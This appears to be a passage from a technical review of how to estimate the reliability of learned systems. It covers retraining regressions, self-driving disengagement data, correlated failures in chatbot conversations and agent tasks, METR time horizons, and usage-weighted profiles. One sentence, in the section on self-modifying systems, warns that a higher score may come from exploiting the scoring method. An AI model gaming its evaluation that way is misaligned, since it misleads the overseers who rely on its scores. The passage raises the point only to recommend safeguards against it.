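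Pan and colleagues nevertheless count retraining as a form of repair, along with changes to an agent's policies and permissions. They recommend including the model version, retrieved documents and tools as variables in the growth model. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Faddi and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures. The growth model tracked the discovery of defects better when it included the learning rate, the mix of attacks and the size of the alterations. The classifier's accuracy could fall and recover during the experiment, which a curve that only improves cannot reproduce.

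### When retraining breaks what worked

Growth models usually assume that a repair does no harm. This isn't always true even of conventional software, because some corrections are themselves faulty. But a faulty correction to a hand-written program often affects only a small part of it, while retraining can cause any input that used to pass to fail.

Suppose that retraining cures 60% of the inputs that fail and breaks 0.5% of those that pass, with both shares weighted by how often the inputs occur in use. These figures are invented. If the failure probability was p, the new one is

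p′ = 0.4p + 0.005(1 − p) = 0.005 + 0.395p

A failure probability of 1% falls to 0.895%. If it was 0.5%, it rises to about 0.70%, even though retraining cured well over half of the failures. The reason is that a good system has few failures to cure and many successes to break. Setting p′ equal to p gives the break-even point:

p = 0.005 / 0.605 ≈ 0.83%

Retraining helps a system above this level and harms one below it.

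If each round of retraining cures the same share of failures and breaks the same share of passing inputs, the failure probability settles at 0.83%. A system that starts at 5% goes to 2.48%, 1.48%, 1.08% and 0.93% over four rounds. An exponential curve through the first two values would predict 0.30% after the fourth round. The limit comes from the retraining process rather than the difficulty of the task, although the sequence looks like growth towards an irreducible rate. Halving the share of passing inputs broken in each round would lower the limit to 0.41%. In practice, the share of failures cured is likely to shrink as the easier ones disappear, which would raise the limit.

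An assessor can measure cures and breakages separately by running both versions on the same fresh demands. In 10,000 conversations, the example chatbot that started at 1% would have about 60 failures that the new version cures and 50 that it introduces. The difference of about 10 is no larger than its standard error of √(60 + 50), or 10.5. The assessor would need about 38,000 conversations to make the expected improvement just significant at the 95% level. Using a separate sample for each version would take even more conversations, because chance differences in the difficulty of the demands would add uncertainty.

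A library of old failures is a poor substitute because developers have probably trained on those cases, and because it contains few of the ordinary demands that the system used to handle correctly. An assessor who tested only past failures would see the 60 that retraining fixed but miss the 50 new failures it introduced.

Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection to forecasting from a trend. Even if most updates improve a self-driving car, one update can make it much worse, and the most important forecast for safety is the one made just after the latest update. The fitted curve contains no evidence about that update until the next failure, which may come surprisingly early. Anthropic traced a decline in Claude Code to three separate changes, which shows that updates can make a commercial AI product worse, but not how often they do.

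The objection would be much weaker if developers could show that every update makes hazardous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues think no one has yet worked out how to show this, and that it may be infeasible. They suggest that simulator tests before each release, libraries of regression tests and limits on what training may change could help.

The problem is worse for systems that modify themselves. Pan and colleagues warn that a lasting update that a system makes to itself may damage abilities it already had, and that a higher task score may come from exploiting the scoring method. They recommend giving each such update a version number, testing it independently and comparing failure rates before and after it. People should confirm any change that could have serious consequences.

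### When testers do not follow the operational profile

The third assumption is that testers use the system as customers will. Chen, Mathur and Rego found in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates Obtained Using Time-Domain Models* that the testing method changes the reliability estimate from Musa's execution-time model, which has the same exponential form as Goel–Okumoto. They concluded that growth models need further data from testing, such as how much of the code the tests covered.

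A program for searching data, an example Malaiya uses, shows the effect. If testers mostly enter numbers, they will find and remove the faults that numbers reveal, and failures will become rare. A growth curve fitted to these tests would make the program look nearly finished, even though the faults that affect text may all remain.

Engineers can try to correct for the difference with a compression factor, as Musa and Ackerman did. Malaiya reports that Musa estimated this factor at 8 to 20, depending on the size of the system, and says that more research is needed. If two assessors chose values at opposite ends of that range, their field forecasts could differ by a factor of 2.5.

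A single factor is even less reliable for a retrained system, because developers often train on the kinds of cases testers favour. For example, hard disputes might make up half of a hypothetical chatbot's tests but only 2% of its actual use.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard disputes | 20% | 5% |
| Failures on routine questions | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Failure probability in tests | 10.25% | 2.95% |
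| Failure probability in use | 0.89% | 0.98% |

Failures in the tests fall by 71%, but customers see slightly more failures. The compression factor has changed from about 11.5 to 3, so applying the old factor to the new test result would give an estimated failure rate in use of 0.26%, about a quarter of the true rate. An assessor can avoid this error by treating the two kinds of conversation as separate strata.

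Code coverage, which Chen and colleagues proposed for conventional programs, would not reveal the problem either, because a neural network runs largely the same code for a hard dispute as for a routine question.

### Growth curves for self-driving cars

California's disengagement reports are the best-known field data used to fit growth models to learned systems. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) used the records of Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles in the state since 2014, and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015. None of the other 18 companies that reported for 2017 had reached 10,000 miles.

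Merkel compared the Musa–Okumoto model with the Gompertz model, an S-shaped curve in which failures become more frequent as testers gain skill, then less frequent. The reports gave only monthly totals, so he could not use the usual likelihood formulas, which need exact failure times. He fitted each model by minimising the squared distance between its curve and the cumulative failure count. The standard error of the Musa–Okumoto fit was 2.5 for both companies, against 5.7 for Gompertz on Waymo's data and 7.6 on Cruise's.

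He then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the data from the remaining months. Musa–Okumoto predicted somewhat too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but Merkel judged both forecasts broadly consistent with the data. The Gompertz fit did not produce plausible parameters for either company.

These close fits are weaker evidence than they appear. Each cumulative total includes all the earlier disengagements, so the points are bound to lie near some smooth rising curve. Merkel also notes that Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports, and that it made many improvements through simulation. California miles may therefore be a poor measure of how much testing and repair the software had received. He suggests that companies report the fleet's total mileage at each disengagement,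 which would allow a proper likelihood fit.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied several growth models to disengagements. Outsiders can't choose the right model in advance because they know too little about how the cars learn, so the paper compared each model's past forecasts with what happened next. Zhao and colleagues report that their study covered 51 months of Waymo data. They improved the forecasts by recalibration, which uses a model's past errors to correct its later forecasts.

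From December 2017, companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used the next two years of reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. It modelled each car's expected number of disengagements on a given day as the miles driven that day multiplied by a rate per mile that could change with the date, and fitted the rate by maximum likelihood. It tried the Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull models, and a spline, a flexible curve that can change direction several times.

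The fitted rates fell for three companies and stayed flat for Zoox. Pan and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same 479 disengagements. They took the data from DR-AIR, a public repository introduced in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), totalled the events and miles for each company in each month, and estimated a constant percentage change in the rate per mile. The intervals below are calculated from their slopes and standard errors, which allow for the clustering of failures.

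| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change, with 95% interval (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.6 throughout | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

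Waymo's improvement is therefore uncertain. The estimated slope amounts to a 38% fall over the two years, but the interval runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Without the correction for clustering, the fall would have looked nearly significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring Waymo's cars than to report progress. They consider the data for Cruise and Pony AI consistent with measurable improvement per mile.

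The hundredfold fall for Pony AI depends on very little driving. In the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that averaged about ten miles a day. The data for Zoox are also thin, and the interval around its flat estimate is wide enough to include a moderate improvement.

Hong and colleagues compared models by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores better. For Waymo, the three standard growth models scored between 2,769.7 and 2,770.6, too close to choose between them, while the spline scored 2,756.2. For Pony AI, the spline was better by 19 points. Smooth growth curves thus missed real variation in both companies' records. Pan and colleagues found the most clustering for these same two companies.

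A total failure count can also combine failures that respond differently to repair. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated the causes of disengagement for Waymo cars in San Francisco that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. In one group of cars, disengagements blamed on software first became more frequent, then fell markedly after about six months. The standard power-law growth model fitted this rise and fall too poorly to support a forecast. Disengagements blamed on perception, where the car fails to detect objects accurately, settled at a nearly constant rate per day after about 100 days. Per mile, they became more frequent in cars that had driven over 18,000 miles.

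The perception failures look like an irreducible component, but the analysis cannot establish this. Jäger and colleagues had no record of software versions and assumed that all the cars in the software group received the same updates. They also measured time from when each car entered service, so changes in its failures over time may reflect worn sensors or a move to harder routes as well as software changes.

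### What a disengagement does not measure

A disengagement occurs when the car signals the driver to take over or the driver decides to. Taking over may prevent a crash, but a driver may also do it out of nervousness when the car is coping well, or because the ride is uncomfortable. A car can also do something dangerous that neither it nor the driver detects, and if by luck there is no crash, nothing is recorded.

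The recorded takeover rate is the rate of dangerous situations multiplied by the share in which a person or the system triggers a takeover, plus the rate of unnecessary takeovers. All three can change as the car improves, which can make the recorded rate misleading. Zhao and colleagues point out that a driver who rarely needs to act may pay less attention and trust the car more.

| Per 1,000 miles | Early version | Later version |
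|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share that lead to a takeover | 90% | 60% |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recorded disengagements | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| Dangerous situations without a takeover | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Disengagements fall by 59%, while dangerous situations without a takeover more than triple. The car itself has improved by only 20%, and the car and driver together have become less safe. An analyst could fit a growth model perfectly to the falling disengagement series and wrongly conclude that the car and driver together had become safer.

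Merkel considers it plausible that disengagements rise and fall with the crashes that would happen without a safety driver. He cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues in which Waymo's accidents increased linearly with distance, with no sign of reliability growth. He argues that safety drivers had probably prevented many crashes and that other road users had caused some of the rest. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the link between disengagements and crashes without a safety driver unmeasured. He also warns regulators against using reported disengagements as a threshold for approval, because companies might then tell drivers not to take over in marginal cases.

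Zhao and colleagues accept growth models for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. In safety assessment, they would use the models only indirectly, to supply the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference. The developer would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the log and add the dangerous situations that nobody caught. The model's past predictions would also need to have been correct about as often as their confidence levels implied, including at 99%, and researchers have rarely tested growth models at that level.

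## Conversations and agents whose earlier outcomes affect later ones

Both ways of estimating reliability usually treat failures as independent events. This assumption often fails for language models, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. If the billing chatbot gets a customer's tariff wrong in its second reply, it may base the next ten replies on the same error. The estimated failure rate can still be right on average, but the interval around it will be too narrow, and an assessor may accept the service on weaker evidence than she thinks she has.

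### How outcomes become linked

Within a conversation, earlier turns can affect later ones through retained context. Separate conversations can also affect one another's outcomes or fail for a common reason. Zhao lists shared customers, incidents, caches, retrieved documents and server routes as possible causes. A customer with an unusual contract may get the same error each time she writes, and one outdated policy document can cause errors in every conversation that draws on it until someone replaces it.

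Agents can also share tools and the model they run on. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying such agents' reliabilities. For example, a company may use one agent to do a task and another to check it. If each fails on 10% of tasks, both will fail on 1% of tasks when their failures are independent, but on 5.5% when the correlation between their failures is 0.5.

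### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give as precise an estimate as the linked tests do. For n turns in conversations of m turns each, it is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same conversation. The denominator comes from the variance of a sum. Each turn adds its own variance, plus a covariance ρ times as large for each of the other m − 1 turns.

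Take 2,000 chatbot turns in 100 conversations of 20, with 40 failed turns and a ρ of 0.3. At a failure rate of 2%, this correlation means that if one turn fails, any other turn in the same conversation has a 31% chance of failing. The effective sample size is

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 2,000 / 6.7 ≈ 300

The standard error is therefore 0.81 percentage points, compared with 0.31 if independence is assumed. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%, while the usual formula would give 1.4% to 2.6%.

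Making the conversations longer would add little information. If each of the 100 conversations had 100 turns, the effective sample size would rise only to 326, and it could never exceed 100/0.3, or 333. Spreading the original 2,000 turns over 200 conversations of ten turns each would raise the effective sample size to about 540.

The same problem affects failure rates measured over time. A Poisson model with an average of 40 failures a week predicts between 28 and 52 in most weeks, but with this much clustering, counts from 8 to 72 would be normal. A manager who relied on the Poisson range could mistake a lucky week for an improvement. The correction that Pan and colleagues applied to clustered disengagements would widen the range if the assessor had enough weeks of data to measure the clustering.

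### Using whole conversations as evidence

The simplest remedy is to count conversations instead of turns, if the claim can also be made per conversation. Suppose the 40 failed turns came from six conversations: three with eight failures each, one with six and two with five each. If a conversation fails when any of its turns fails, the estimated failure probability per conversation is 6%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 11.5%.

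An assessor who needs the rate per turn can keep it and calculate a cluster-robust standard error. For each conversation, she subtracts the expected number of failures, 0.4, from the actual number and squares the result. The 94 clean conversations contribute 0.16 each, and each conversation with eight failures contributes 57.8. The total across all conversations is 262. Dividing its square root by the 2,000 turns gives a standard error of 0.81 percentage points, the same as before, but she did not have to know ρ or assume that every pair of turns is equally correlated.

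This method still assumes the conversations are independent. She should group the turns by customer if customers return often, and by hour or day if outages affect everyone at once. She also needs many groups. With all the failures in six conversations, the standard error is itself uncertain.

Another option is the block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the record by drawing whole blocks, such as days, with replacement and calculates the failure rate for each resample. The spread of these rates shows how uncertain the estimate is. Zhao recommends that logs preserve the order and boundaries of conversations, the rules for resetting memory, and identifiers for shared customers and services, because assessors need this information to group the results.

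### A hidden Markov model of long sessions

Grouping corrects the uncertainty of an average, but it doesn't describe how the chance of failure changes during a conversation. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, estimate that change with a hidden Markov model. They assume that a session is always in one of K states that nobody can observe directly. The language model may answer nearly everything correctly in one state and fail most of the time in another.

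The session is equally likely to start in any state. For each task, the current state and the type of task determine the probability of success. The session then stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A run of failures suggests that the session is in a bad state and that the next task is also likely to fail.

Write θ(s) for the probability of success in state s, averaged over the types of task in the operational profile, and A(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. The probability of n successes in a row, starting from state s, is

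R(s, 1) = θ(s)

R(s, n) = θ(s) · Σ A(s, s′) · R(s′, n − 1)

where the sum runs over all the possible next states s′.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on four public datasets. BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE-H (multiple-choice reading comprehension) covered reasoning, while DS-1000 (data science) and MBPP (basic Python) covered programming. Each model answered the reasoning questions in one conversation and the programming questions in another, one dataset after the other, with the full history kept in context. Automatic checks marked each answer right or wrong.

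To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to the first 70% of each session and compared its predictions with the rest. They chose three states for Claude on reasoning and for GPT-5.2 on programming. A single state, which treats outcomes as independent, predicted best for the other two sessions. The three states for Claude on reasoning had very different success rates. The average stays in the table follow from the fitted probabilities.

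| State | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 97.8% | 45 tasks |
| 2 | 16.2% | 93.9% | 16 tasks |
| 3 | 66.0% | 95.2% | 21 tasks |

With these figures, the chance that the next two tasks will both succeed is 89% for a session in state 1 and 3% for a session in state 2. Over both domains, the estimated probability of 20 successes in a row was about 0.13 for one model and 0.15 for the other.

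The hidden Markov model also gave a much wider interval for Claude's reasoning than a model with independent outcomes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues take this as a sign that assuming independence can make assessors overconfident. It can when outcomes are dependent, but their data give only weak evidence of dependence. For Claude on reasoning, the held-out results were only 1.24 times as probable under a three-state model as under a one-state model. For GPT-5.2 on programming, the ratio was 1.31.

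The width of the interval is not good evidence of dependence either. When the researchers randomly shuffled Claude's reasoning results, which should remove any effect of order, the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. In simulated data with independent outcomes, the interval was 0.146 wide under the three-state model and 0.026 under the independent model. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from estimating more quantities. When the simulated data contained lasting states, the hidden Markov model predicted new outcomes far better and its estimate was closer to the truth, so the method can work where dependence is strong.

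The sessions were also artificial, since the researchers built them from benchmark questions. Real customers respond to a bad answer by rephrasing, asking for a correction or giving up, so failures change which demands come next. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say it is not direct evidence about accumulated context in real use. State 2 might reflect a run of hard questions. Reordering the recorded results could not settle this, because the model did not answer the questions again in the new order. Asking the same questions in fresh sessions, and in several orders, would separate the effect of context from question difficulty.

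### Bounds that do not assume independence

An assessor who can't justify any model of dependence can use a bound that holds however the turns within a conversation depend on each other. If all 2,000 turns in the 100 conversations succeed, the usual formula, which assumes independent turns, gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure probability per turn. If only the conversations are independent, she can say with 95% confidence that at most 3.0% of all conversations contain a failed turn. In the worst case, every turn in such a conversation fails, so the bound per turn is also 3.0%, about 20 times the usual one.

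Salako and Zhao (2023) removed the need to assume that even separate tests are independent. According to Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, the method includes the assessor's doubts about independence in a conservative Bayesian calculation, so the resulting bounds remain valid when tests are dependent.

A simpler Bayesian calculation shows that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly reduce confidence in a system. An assessor starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. She is 99% sure that her tests are independent, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that every test repeats the outcome of the first. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the tests repeat the first outcome has risen to 91%, because a system with a high failure probability could easily pass one test but would almost never pass 2,000 independent ones.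 Her confidence that the failure probability is below 1% is only about 11%, compared with almost 100% if she had been certain that the tests were independent. Stronger earlier evidence that failures are rare would make the effect smaller.

### Failure within one agent task

An agent can ruin a long task with one early mistake. The research organisation METR measures how agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. It finds how long people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

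Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, measured in human time, does not depend on how far it has got. If h is the 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of the task therefore squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The length it completes 80% of the time is

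ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the length it completes half the time. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the agent would reach 80% on 19-minute tasks, 90% on 9-minute tasks and 99% on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord points out that a constant hazard would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks that must all succeed and agents seldom recovered from mistakes.

METR's figures give lower ratios. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons of the models tested were 0.17 to 0.25 times as long as their 50% horizons. Ord considered the 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

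### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

A low ratio suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they progress, and Ord concluded in 2026 that their hazard declines. But tasks of mixed difficulty can produce the same curve, as he noted in a 2025 footnote. In an invented example, every task has a constant hazard, but 40% of tasks at each length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours.

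| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 54% | 98% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 12% | 94% | 61% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |

The first and last rows match the 80% and 50% horizons that METR reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The overall success rate falls quickly at first because the agent fails the hard tasks as they get longer. It then falls slowly because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

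Another author named Zhao, Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general result for the curve that METR fits:

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β). If this ratio is below one quarter, the hazard within each task could be constant, falling or rising, and no amount of further data on average success at each task length could show which.

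The ratio also depends on how the analyst fits the curve. Ruiqi Zhao used METR's public data but kept only tasks that a model had attempted at least twice. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the slope implies a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.09. On METR's newer set of tasks, the slopes for ten leading models imply ratios from 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.25 for Gemini 3 Pro. An outside researcher made these refits, so they may differ from METR's own figures.

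The choice of curve matters even more to anyone who needs high reliability. With METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about four minutes. The mixture in the table implies about one minute, and METR's curve through the same two horizons implies seven seconds. METR judged its data too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%. An assessor who needs 99% success on ten-minute tasks should test the agent on many such tasks, since she can't safely extrapolate from a 50% horizon.

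### What repeated runs can reveal

Running the same task twice provides information that the average curve lacks. Ruiqi Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty, Z, and a common shape, k, for the way the hazard changes within a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. The chance of success is

p = e^(−Z · (t/c)^k)

where c is a constant that sets the time scale. If two runs of the same task are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. A single run on a task 2^(1/k) times as long has the same chance. If the hazard is constant, two successes on a one-hour task are therefore as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If k is 2, they are as likely as one success on a task of about 85 minutes. An analyst can estimate k by comparing the two success curves.

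None of the intervals in Ruiqi Zhao's main analysis supported a falling hazard. On METR's original tasks, all five leading models had a rising hazard. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate of 1/k was 0.43 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.79), where 1 means a constant hazard and lower values mean a rising one. These estimates compare only runs that started at different times, because runs launched together may fail for a shared reason and make the hazard appear to rise.

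Results on the newer tasks were less certain. Only five leading models had enough runs from different batches, and three of those had a clearly rising hazard. When the analysis used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had a clearly rising hazard. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty increases with task length faster for agents than for people. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because no task appears at more than one length.

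Measuring outcomes step by step would give more direct evidence. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model in which each step has its own baseline probability that the event of interest occurs, given that it has not occurred before:

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + the effects of the experimental conditions

Here h(t) is the hazard at step t, and α(t) lets the hazard vary from step to step. In that work, the event is the agent's first "claim", which ends the run. Runs without a claim stop after 20 steps. To study reliability, an assessor could apply the same formula to the first unrecovered error, if an oracle could identify the step where it occurred.

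### Consistency between runs

A user who gives an agent the same job every day needs to know whether it will keep succeeding. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by having each agent attempt every task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service problems from τ-bench. The researchers excluded another 24 airline problems because earlier work had found errors in them.

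If q is the share of the five runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency score is (2q − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves every task in exactly three of five runs has a consistency of 0.04, though both have a success rate of 60%. The first agent would be easier to use safely, because a company could learn which tasks not to give it.

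The score measures repeatability rather than success, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. With only five runs, the score overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all 15 models and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The researchers set the models' sampling temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness from the choice of words. They used only one agent design per benchmark, so other designs might be more consistent.

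Repeated runs of METR's tasks agree more often. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The two findings are compatible because METR's tasks range from very short to very long, and many are probably either trivial or impossible for a given agent.

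Repeated runs of the same tasks are a poor substitute for new tasks when estimating a failure probability. Five runs of 165 tasks give 825 results. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.8, the 825 results carry about as much information as 196 independent tests, only 31 more than running each task once.

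## Writing an operational profile for a general-purpose model

The supplier of a general-purpose model, unlike the company behind a billing chatbot, cannot list most of what its users will ask, because people use the model for an open-ended range of tasks. It does have records of past requests, and last month's requests form a distribution. People disagree about whether that distribution is stable and detailed enough for a failure probability under it to guide a decision.

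How accurate the profile needs to be depends partly on how close the estimated failure rate is to the acceptable limit. Suppose a buyer will accept a model that fails on no more than 2% of requests. If tests under a rough profile give 0.4%, the true rate could be four times as high without changing the decision. If they give 1.8%, a modest change in what people ask could raise the true rate above the limit.

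### What usage records contain

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study published by OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one message from each. Language models removed personal details and sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read them.

Practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages. In a second classification, based on intent, users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and expressed views or feelings in 11%.

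The sample covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out business and education plans. It also excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in. An employer could not assume that its staff use ChatGPT in the same proportions.

Users of another provider's model may differ too. Anthropic collects similar statistics about Claude with a system called Clio, and one study found that programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap with ChatGPT partly to different users and partly to that study's focus on conversations that might involve an occupational task. The narrower focus cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every programming message to ChatGPT were for work, programming would make up only about 16% of work messages, given the share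 of ChatGPT messages that were for work in June 2025.

Use also changes quickly. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of ChatGPT use, mainly because existing users changed what they asked rather than because new users arrived. With only these two categories, the profile-error bound allows the failure probability to change by up to 20 percentage points, but the likely change is much smaller. For example, if the model failed on 3% of work messages and 1% of the others, the overall failure rate would fall from 1.94% to 1.54%.

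### Turning usage shares into a reliability claim

Usage shares can serve as weights for test results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this called HIP-LLM, which estimates the probability that a model will complete the next n tasks without failure under a stated profile. Each task must begin in a fresh session so that outcomes are independent.

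The assessor divides the model's uses into domains and each domain into subdomains, then tests the model in each subdomain and counts the successes. In the published experiment, the coding domain contained basic Python and data-science problems, and the reasoning domain contained the reading-comprehension datasets BoolQ and RACE-H.

Next, she links the subdomains within each domain, because a model's results on data science are informative about its basic Python. The method treats separate domains, such as coding and reasoning, as unrelated. Each domain has an average success probability, μ, and a number, ν, that expresses how closely its subdomains cluster around that average. For given values of μ and ν, C successes in N tests give a subdomain the estimate

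(C + μν) / (N + ν)

so ν works like a number of imaginary earlier tests with a success rate of μ.

The assessor rarely knows μ and ν well enough to justify a single prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a set of priors. For example, she might believe that average success in reasoning is between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 tests. The method repeats the calculation for priors across the set and reports the lowest and highest results. The table uses a simplified version that tries all values of μ and ν in those ranges. The full method puts probability distributions on μ and ν, lets the settings of those distributions vary, and updates the distributions with the test results.

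| Tests in the subdomain | Successes | Observed success rate | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 55% | 70% to 84% |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 55% to 57% |

The prior hardly affects the estimates with 2,000 tests, but with 20 it puts every estimate in the range well above the observed rate, because the assessor expected this subdomain to resemble the rest of its domain. Linking subdomains makes the estimates more stable when there are few tests, but it can also hide a real weakness in one subdomain.

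She then weights the subdomains by use. If W is a domain's share of use, Ω a subdomain's share of its domain, and θ the success probability in that subdomain, the overall success probability is

s = Σ W · Σ Ω · θ

where the first sum runs over domains and the second over the subdomains of each. The probability of n successes in a row is sⁿ, which the method averages over the remaining uncertainty in s.

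The profile's weights matter most for a model whose accuracy varies widely between tasks, such as GPT-4o, which scores 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. For example, if the mix changed from 90% BoolQ and 10% RACE-H to the reverse, GPT-4o's probability of success on a task would fall from 87.3% to 58.8%, and its probability of ten successes in a row would fall from 26% to 0.5%.

The same change of mix affects Claude Sonnet 4.5 far less. It scored 90% and 84%, so its success probability falls only from 89.4% to 84.6%. A rough profile is therefore good enough for a model that performs evenly across tasks, and an assessor can check whether a model does so before spending money on measuring how it is used.

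The experiments do not test HIP-LLM on real use. As a demonstration only, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the weights in proportion to the sizes of the benchmarks, which gave reasoning 85% of the total. Some of the published results also need checking. The text reports that all four models have a 0.80 to 0.87 probability of succeeding on the next task, but GPT-4o's scores and the published weights give 0.68. In a simulation with a known answer, two sets of HIP-LLM medians lie wholly outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible. These discrepancies do not undermine the formulas, but the results are not yet good evidence that the method works in practice.

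### How finely to divide the requests

HIP-LLM leaves the choice of domains to the assessor, so another assessor could choose differently and get a different answer. Broad categories also combine tasks of very unequal difficulty. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a classifier that sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. The instructions' examples of "doing" include making an email more formal and writing the configuration files that package a piece of software. A model could easily be reliable at editing emails but not at writing configuration files.

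A shift in the mix of requests within a category can change the failure probability even if the category's share stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify their own text, and in the rest they asked for new text. If a model failed on 1% of requests to modify text and 4% of requests for new text, it would fail on 2% of writing messages. For users with the opposite mix, it would fail on 3%.

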